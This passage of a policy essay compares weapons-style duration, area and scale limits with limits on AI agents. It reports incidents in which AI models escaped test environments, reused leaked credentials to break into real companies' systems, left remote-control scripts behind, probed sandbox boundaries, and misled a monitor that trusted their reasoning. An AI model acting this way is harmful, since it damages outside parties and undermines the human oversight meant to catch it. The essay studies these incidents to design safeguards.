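Agents should also be interrupted because their interpretation of their surroundings can shift during a run. This reason does not apply to weapons such as missiles, whose target profile normally stays the same during flight. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model's reasoning had clearly identified signs of the real internet in only about 1% of actions.

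A fresh reader may notice problems that an agent in the middle of a task explains away, even if the reader is another copy of the same model. This is a good reason to review a long run partway through. An automatic reviewer could do this at any hour, so the agent would not have to wait until morning.

Reminding the agent of its instructions is a weaker remedy. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with an added message about which systems the model could touch. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the message came immediately before its next action, and in 40% when three turns came in between. The three runs that Anthropic charted in detail averaged roughly 40 to 210 actions an hour, so the effect of an hourly reminder would have worn off long before the next one.

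Unlike a mine, an agent can also report that its task no longer makes sense. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an extra instruction allowing it to end an impossible task without penalty, the model did so every time, within four turns of finding its target gone. Giving the model this option originally might have prevented that incident with fewer drawbacks than a timer.

Without such an option, the model's judgement was unreliable. In the original run, it broke off its attack after recognising a real company's name. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases, so the company suspects the original outcome was lucky.

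A duration limit would also work differently for agents. Most weapons, though not mines, run out of fuel or battery power within hours even if their commander sets no limit. An agent can continue for as long as someone pays for the computing. The Mythos 5 run ended because the session timed out, and the Opus 4.6 run because the model had used up its budget of text to process, but in both cases the harm had already happened.

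Stopping an agent also does not stop everything it has started. This is partly true of weapons, because the effects of an attack can continue after it ends. The ICRC holds that an attacker must consider all foreseeable civilian harm, including indirect effects, with no cut-off in time or distance. If a strike on a power station would leave a hospital without electricity a week later, the attacker has to count that harm. But a munition that has destroyed itself makes no more attacks.

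An agent can leave behind jobs and scripts that still work after it stops. Suppose the online shop's agent schedules a nightly job to delete old test orders, but the job also matches some real ones. Even if the agent stops at eleven as planned, the job will delete customers' orders at three. The research model placed a script for remote control on an outside system, and ending the run would not have removed it. A time-out therefore needs to stop the agent, cancel its scheduled jobs, withdraw its credentials and list what it has changed.

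### Area

An area limit helps the user of a weapon know the place where it will operate, and reduces the number of unexpected things it can encounter. A permission scope does much the same for an agent. If the online shop's agent can open only the payment code and a test server, it cannot access customers' orders, however long it runs and whether or not anyone is watching.

A small mistake in drawing a boundary on a map usually has a small effect. If a commander sets the edge of an area 200 metres too far east, the weapon gains a strip 200 metres wide, and the commander can find out what is in it. Networks have no comparable distances, so a small mistake can have a large effect. In the 2026 tests, one unintended connection put much of the public internet within reach, and a company on another continent was no further away than the test machine. According to Anthropic, the research model scanned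 roughly 9,000 possible targets.

An agent's reach can also grow while it works, whereas a drone cannot pick up extra fuel on the way to its target. Mythos 5 got onto the internet using login details it found inside the exercise, and later entered a company's database using details that another party's system had leaked. Whoever sets an agent's permission scope has to consider both the access the agent starts with and any further access it could find within that scope.

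The incidents also involved confusion between what the models could reach and what they had permission to use. Opus 4.7's reasoning acknowledged that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the test network and had the right name. Anthropic tested what would have made a difference by replaying parts of the run with added evidence:

| Evidence added to the run | Replays in which the model acted against the real company |
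|---|---|
| None | about 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | about 67% |
| A notice on the company's system forbidding access | about 23%, mostly only reading |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Stating that access was forbidden had a large effect, while better evidence that the company was real changed almost nothing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now advises testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if an engineer leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make the claim false.

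Instructions alone are not enough, because their effect can fade, as it did with the reminders to Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it had needed several layers of defence but had relied on one, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision, before the real tests begin. For weapons, the nearest equivalent is testing a fence or a geofence before relying on it.

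An area limit can do little when a task needs wide access. In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. A permission scope can still help with such tasks because it can allow some kinds of action and not others. An agent that researches suppliers, for example, might be able to read the whole web but unable to post, buy or send anything.

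### Scale

Weapons and agents share the arithmetic behind a scale limit. For a group of identical agents, the expected number of harmful errors is:

errors = copies × hours × actions per hour × chance of a harmful error per action

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions an hour and makes one harmful error in every 10,000 actions. That speed is about ten times the most that the fastest charted test run could have reached, but the comparisons below do not depend on it.

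| Arrangement | Actions | Expected harmful errors | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for 10 minutes | 333 | 0.03 | about 3% |
| One copy for 8 hours | 16,000 | 1.6 | about 80% |
| 100 copies for 10 minutes | 33,333 | 3.3 | about 96% |
| 100 copies for 8 hours | 1,600,000 | 160 | almost certain |

The last column assumes that errors are independent. Cutting a run from eight hours to ten minutes reduces the expected errors by a factor of 48, but 48 copies running for ten minutes are as risky as one copy running for eight hours. A cap on duration therefore does little without a cap on the number of copies. To keep expected errors below 0.1, a company would have to allow fewer than 1,000 actions across all copies. That would let one copy run for half an hour, or a hundred copies run for 18 seconds each.

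Limiting each munition does not limit the total force an army can use, because the army can use more munitions. But a second drone has to come from a factory, while a second agent needs only more computing and can start within seconds. Crootof cites Scharre's observation that malware can copy itself and spread, which no physical weapon can do. An agent that can start other agents has some of this ability. A limit of 1,000 actions per agent does not cap the total if the agent can start ten helpers with 1,000 actions each, so all of them would have to draw on one shared budget.

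The incidents illustrate how failures that are rare in a single run turn up across many. In July Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins. At that rate, a laboratory that ran a hundred such tests would probably have seen no break-ins.

Four of those six runs mistook the same real company for the same invented one, so the errors were not independent. Anthropic suspects that some of the user accounts the model found in the company's system came from other AI instances. Shared mistakes change what a cap on copies achieves. Suppose the hundred copies in the example always make the same errors at the same moment. The expected number of errors over ten minutes is still 3.3, but there is now a 97% chance of none and a 3% chance of about a hundred at once. Capping the copies at ten would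 reduce that hundred to about ten.

Starting the copies one after another would also help. If a company lets one agent finish and has someone check its work before the other 99 begin, the reviewer may catch a mistake that all the copies share. But the reviewer could miss it, and a fault that appears only under unusual conditions may not show up in the first run.

The ICRC is stricter about unpredictability in groups of weapons. It considers the behavior of complex swarms hard to predict except as probabilities, and thinks that swarms based on machine learning would probably be unlawful by nature. No such rule covers groups of AI agents, and most of them do work where some chance of error is acceptable.

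Deciding what to count is harder. Every engagement by a weapon matters, but most of an agent's actions only read a file or run a test. A cap on all actions would interrupt harmless work, while a single permitted action might email 50,000 customers. When Mythos 5 published its software, each upload was one action, but fifteen outside systems installed the software within an hour.

The treaty on cluster munitions dealt with a similar problem by counting the submunitions inside a shell, because counting shells would have missed most of the explosions. A useful cap for agents would also count effects, such as the number of message recipients, the amount of money paid and the number of records deleted. The online shop could let its agent read any number of files but refund no more than £1,000 a night.

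### Lives, enemies and self-made changes

Even where the reasoning carries over, a limit that suits a weapon may be far too strict for an agent. A wrongful strike can kill people, which nobody can undo, but a developer can repair most of a coding agent's mistakes in an hour by restoring the previous version. Irreversible actions were rare in Anthropic's February sample. The 2026 incidents included harm that was harder to repair, because a company cannot make copied data secret again, even though it can restore a deleted record from a backup.

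The legal duties also differ. The ICRC bases its argument on a duty to judge in advance every strike a weapon might make, and it holds that instructions given beforehand are not a sufficient precaution alone. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet has no comparable duty to foresee each change. If the agent spoils a column, the user can notice and fix it the next day.

Weapons also have to work against an enemy. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons an autonomous weapon is less reliable in war than a similar system would be in peacetime. An agent that sorts a company's own files seldom faces deliberate deception, so it may be safe to let it run longer. If an agent reads incoming email, its limits should be closer to those for a weapon, because a fraudster can write a message designed to redirect it, and more messages arrive the longer it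 runs. An agent can also go wrong without being deceived, as in the Opus 4.7 incident, where a coincidence of names was enough.

Agents need a stricter rule than weapons do against changing their own limits, because a coding agent may well have permission to edit the file that sets its time limit, while a mine has no means of rewriting its timer. For weapons, the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS barred significant changes by a weapon to its own mission parameters. It also called for states to review later modifications that significantly affected how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

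Some models have tried to get past restrictions when a task seemed to require it. Anthropic gave its models simulated software tasks that they could finish only by probing or crossing the boundary of the test environment. Mythos 5 attempted to cross it in 59% of runs, the newer Opus 5 in 15%, and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic does not know how closely such tests predict behaviour in real use, and the models may have recognised that the tasks were artificial.

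The trend is encouraging, but a limit should not depend on it. The timer or budget needs to be kept where the agent has no permission to change it, for example with the service that supplies the model. Anthropic asks its testing partners to keep the keys that give access to the model outside the test environment, which also makes it harder for an agent to start extra copies of itself.

### The case for and against

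The argument for adopting the limits is strongest when an agent can affect outsiders and nobody is watching. People could have intervened in the 2026 tests at any time, but they did not know they needed to. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, and Anthropic found it in August. Three organisations were involved in the other incidents, and the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. A timer or a budget works even if nobody notices a problem, the boundary is wrong, or the agent's account of events is misleading.

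Automatic monitors could do some of this work, but they can fail for the same reason as the agent. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews records after the event, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic showed it only the messages and actions, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A count of an agent's actions does not depend on how the agent explains them.

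The argument against carrying the limits over is that most agents are easier to stop than weapons. If an enemy jams a munition's radio link, the munition may continue without its operator. Most agents depend on a model running in a data centre, so cutting the connection stops them, although this doesn't work for an agent running on its user's own hardware. Limits set in advance matter most for weapons that nobody can recall, and few agents are that hard to stop.

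Opponents can also point to more precise remedies. A monitor can end a run when it leaves its permitted scope, while a timer also ends runs that are going well. Another safeguard that Anthropic tested checks each action before the agent takes it. It would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 run and 55% in the Opus 4.7 run, but only 7% in the research model's. The practices that Anthropic asked of its testing partners in August don't include a cap on running time or on the number of copies. The company evidently thought isolation, clear scope and live monitoring dealt better with what had gone wrong. Caps on time also remove much of the benefit of unattended work.

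The case against a general time limit is stronger for ordinary work. A timer adds little protection when a coding agent's changes wait for approval and its server has no outside network access. Time limits are easier to justify when an agent can send messages, move money or change live systems while its user is asleep. Even then, a limit on the number of consequential actions fits the danger better than a limit on hours, because it can stop an agent that does harm quickly without interrupting long, harmless work.

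| Element of the weapons proposals | Carries over? | Form it would take for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the number of engagements | Whole | A shared budget for messages, payments and deletions, covering all copies and helpers |
| No change to mission parameters without a human | Whole | Limits stored where the agent cannot edit them |
| Limit on area | In part | A permission scope that someone has tested, together with an explicit instruction; distance has no equivalent |
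| Limit on duration | In part | A review by a fresh reader after a set number of actions, and cancellation of whatever the agent leaves running |
| Use only where no civilians are present | In part | Isolated test systems for risky work; impossible for agents whose job is to serve customers |
| Duty to judge every possible strike in advance | Not at all | None; users can correct most errors afterwards |

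For the online shop's overnight job, this would mean giving the agent the payment code and a test server, with no route to the internet or the live shop. The shop could allow it as many actions as it needs, let it start no more than three helpers, and cancel any scheduled jobs when the run ends. The shop would have little reason to stop the agent at eight o'clock. If the shop later lets the agent answer customers and issue refunds, it should first decide how many replies and refunds the agent may handle before a person looks at them.

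## Who would be bound, and how a breach would be shown

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon already has a legal duty to judge the attack, and the proposed limits on duration, area and scale would specify what that duty requires. A person who starts an AI agent has no general duty of this kind. If the agent harms someone, a court has to apply older rules, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) calls the lack of an established doctrine for such failures an open challenge.

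### What the user of an agent owes to others

Negligence is the most general of the older rules. In Britain, a claimant has to show that the user owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them a loss. The user must also have been able to foresee the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that this is hard to apply to agents, because an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. A user can foresee the steps that a task obviously requires, but perhaps little else. If the online shop asks its agent to refund late orders, the shop can foresee some mistaken refunds, but it might not foresee the agent breaking into a courier's database to find out which orders were late.

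The ICRC interprets the law of war as forbidding commanders to activate a weapon if they cannot foresee what it might strike, whereas a civilian user who could not reasonably have foreseen a harm is not liable for it in negligence. This difference may narrow as people learn how agents go wrong. After the break-ins of 2026, a company that tests an agent's hacking skills would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected the agent to attack a stranger's computer.

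Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, looks instead to the law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, such as lawyers and company directors. Kolt relies mainly on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law. Under the Restatement, the person who gives the instructions, called the principal, is liable for wrongs the agent commits within its authority, and for harm caused by the principal's own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. Only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent in this sense, so Kolt uses the rules as a model for new law and does not claim that they already cover software.

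The rule on negligent supervision is agency law's closest equivalent to a duration limit. A court might decide that leaving an AI agent unsupervised with a payment system for twelve hours was negligent, but users would learn this only after something had gone wrong. The Restatement again limits liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict.

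Copying agency law uncritically could discourage supervision. Kolt quotes a warning by the philosopher Matthew Oliver that a principal's liability depends on how much control they exercise, so people who run AI programs could escape liability by not controlling them. A shop that reviewed its agent's work every hour might then be more likely to be held liable than one that never checked it. Kolt would instead allocate liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. Much of the responsibility for a missing time-out could then fall on the company that supplies the agent, because it can build one in for all its customers.

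Under agency law, an agent's authority may end when circumstances change so much that the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal would no longer consent. The ICRC's draft treaty provisions contain a closely similar rule, which requires weapons that nobody can supervise to stop working once they no longer serve their military purpose. Unlike a battery, a human agent can notice such a change. An AI agent may notice it and carry on regardless, as one did in the 2026 tests after its target shut down. Because users cannot yet rely on an AI agent to judge when to stop, a fixed time limit serves as a crude substitute.

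Contracts also involve an outsider, and according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), such cases depend largely on what the outsider knows about the relationship between principal and agent. Suppose the online shop tells its agent to spend no more than £1,000 a night, and the agent orders £5,000 of stock. A supplier who had no reason to know about the cap might be able to hold the shop to the order. A spending cap protects the user better if outsiders can see it, which is an argument for digital authorisations that state what an agent may do.

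In the European Union, producers face stricter rules than users do. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, software and AI systems count as products. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a producer is liable for a defect without proof of negligence, even if the defect arises from what the system learned after its release. A court might one day find an agent defective because it kept running long after its user had forgotten it, but the directive does not settle that question. Contracts and industry rules cover some of what the directive does not. Microsoft's customers accept duties under its code of conduct, and a bank that uses an agent must still satisfy its financial regulator.

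*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a new standard of care for developers, under which an agent's design must enforce the norms of planning that people follow when they genuinely work together. The paper questions agents that wake up on a schedule and act across several channels after asking for permission once, at setup, because that single request does little once the agent has been acting for some time. It therefore calls for further confirmations, and for logs that show when the agent drifted from what the user had delegated. This reasoning is close to the ICRC's for limiting the duration of an attack.

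*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) observes that most of this scholarship relies on the common law and leaves out civil law and other legal traditions. The scholarship is therefore a poor basis for an international rule, because many of the governments that would have to agree to one do not have a common-law system.

### Checking a limit on a weapon

Two drones may look identical even though one stops searching after 30 minutes and the other after six hours. The difference is a number in their software, which an army can change quickly, even after inspectors leave. Nuclear weapons inspectors at least have a physical difference to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, one banned by treaty and one permitted, that looked the same from outside but had different warheads.

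Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed a way round the problem. They wanted to ban most fully autonomous weapons but still allow remotely controlled ones, and recognised that converting one into the other might take only a software switch. They thought it "virtually impossible" to prove that no such switch existed, and expected states to find the attempt too intrusive. Inspectors would instead check afterwards whether a person had controlled a particular attack:

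1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the commands it received and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. Physical keys identify the operator and the commander, and the weapon does not work without them.
2. A device attached to the console calculates a hash of the part of the record that leads up to the attack. A hash is a short code derived from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the file's contents from the code.
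3. The device stores the hash with the time of the command. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be public.
4. A second glass box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fires and receives the code from the first.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes. The state keeps the full records, and produces one if there is enough evidence to suspect a violation.

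If a record does not match its hash, inspectors know that someone has altered it. The hashes reveal no military secrets. If the weapon fired before the console issued a command, that command cannot have caused the shot.

Gubrud and Altmann designed the system to prove human control over each shot, but similar records could show whether an army had kept to a limit. Suppose a console seals a record that a munition began searching at 14:00 and was limited to 30 minutes and to the area within five kilometres of a certain crossroads. Investigators could then check for a breach without reading the software. If the munition hits a bus at 15:10, a passer-by's phone video may be enough to prove it broke the time limit. The crater's position would show whether the munition had stayed inside its area, and investigators could count the strikes to check a limit on engagements.

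This would not catch everyone. A loitering munition destroys its own glass box when it strikes, leaving only the console's record. A cautious commander could enter a six-hour limit for every mission, although investigators could then ask whether six hours was reasonable. An army could also use unregistered weapons. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect national intelligence to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to pose a significant strategic threat, but a few dozen modified drones might escape notice.

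*AI Verification*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, suggests inspecting only enough of a system's software to establish whether any AI in it could control a regulated function. This would be narrower than searching for every hidden switch, but an army could still change the software with an update the day after the inspection.

It is easier to check something physical. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, including those with conventional warheads, because a rule that covered only nuclear-armed missiles would have been harder to verify. Each of the three limits on autonomous weapons has a rough physical counterpart:

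| Limit | Setting in software | Physical counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Timer for the search | Size of the battery or fuel tank |
| Area | Programmed boundary | Maximum range |
| Scale | Maximum number of engagements | Number of munitions on board |

A drone with fuel for 40 minutes cannot search for six hours, whatever its software allows. The cluster munitions treaty contains a similar physical limit, a cap on the number of submunitions in a shell. But a cap on fuel would apply equally to drones that a person controls throughout, and armies would be reluctant to give up endurance they use lawfully. The cap would also be the same over a city as over empty sea, whereas the ICRC's reasoning requires the limit to vary.

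States respect some rules that have no verification system. Gubrud and Altmann mention the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. A single captured weapon can prove a breach of such a ban, because no circumstances make the weapon lawful. States have complied less with rules that permit a weapon in some situations and forbid it in others. For example, the restrictions on submarine warfare collapsed during the world wars. Limits on duration and area depend heavily on the situation, so good records are probably more important for them than for a simple ban.

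### Checking a limit on an agent

Most AI agents should be easier to check than weapons. A company that hosts an agent can record when each run began, what the agent did and when a person last approved anything. Kolt points out that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of their own activity, which human agents do not do automatically. Researchers have also proposed identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in a transaction. Anthropic used logs to reconstruct the 2026 break-ins action by action, though in one case only months later.

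A model's developer does not necessarily hold the whole record of an agent's run. Anthropic could see other companies' agents only one action at a time, so a regulator who wanted to know whether one of them had run for more than eight hours would have to ask the company that operated it.

Run time is also easy to disguise. A company with an eight-hour limit could end every run after seven hours and have a script start another immediately. Its logs would need to show that a person had made a decision between runs, and a click on "continue" is weak evidence of that. Gubrud and Altmann wanted to film the operator's hands because it is similarly difficult to prove that a particular person ordered a shot. A limit on the number of payments made or records deleted avoids this problem if the count carries over between runs.

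People who run an agent on their own hardware hold the only complete record of what it did, and they can delete it. But most kinds of harm to outsiders require the agent to use other people's systems. A bank can count an agent's payments and refuse any over a set limit, even if it doesn't know how long the agent has been running. This works only if the bank can tell that it is dealing with an agent, and it may not be able to if the agent logs in with its owner's password. For self-hosted agents, limits on access and scale are therefore easier to enforce than limits on duration.

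Civilian investigators have a great advantage over arms inspectors because a judge can order a company to hand over its logs. Under the EU's product liability rules, if a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence despite a court order, the court presumes that the product was defective. Hiding the logs may therefore be worse for the producer than revealing them. To prevent tampering, a company could deposit a hash of each day's logs with an outside body, as Gubrud and Altmann proposed for weapons. Such records would help to prove a breach, but they would not stop an agent from committing one.

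### Consensus and the Manchester Compact

The CCW decides by consensus, so one state could block the binding protocol on autonomous weapons that a clear majority wanted to negotiate in November 2026. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to act outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997.

If states leave a consensus forum to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, some of the countries that build the most advanced ones might not join, just as the United States never joined the mine ban. The states that did join could fear falling behind an enemy that had not.

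This fear matters less for civilian AI agents, because making an online shop's agent stop and ask before its hundredth refund gives no enemy a military advantage. A government can also require anyone who offers agents to its citizens to keep logs or provide a time-out, wherever the supplier is based and without other governments' permission. Suppliers might respond by withdrawing their products or investing elsewhere.

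The British government has nevertheless put international agreement first. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
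- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of the four restricts how long an AI system may run, what it may access or how many actions it may take. The first resembles the ICRC's request for supervision and timely intervention, but the ICRC also wanted limits on duration, area and scale. The third would make breaches easier to prove, but it applies to developers, not to a shop that leaves an agent running overnight.

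Burnham's central principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He particularly worries that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. As with "meaningful human control", governments can endorse the principle without agreeing on what would violate it. A cap on how much research AI systems may do before a person reviews it would at least give inspectors something to check. The compact could still include such details, since Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

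Agreement among the whole G20 will be difficult. Its members agreed on principles for emerging technologies in September, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), but those principles aim to speed up innovation, investment and growth. That month a White House official said the United States would press other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China.

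Britain intends to seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Britain waits for every G20 member to agree, the most reluctant government will influence when Britain legislates, much as Russia determined what the CCW could negotiate. Britain could pass a narrower domestic rule without waiting. The rule could require companies to set a budget for consequential actions before leaving an agent unattended, and to keep the logs where the agent cannot alter them. Other governments could copy the rule if it worked, and a smaller group could sign a stricter agreement without the rest.
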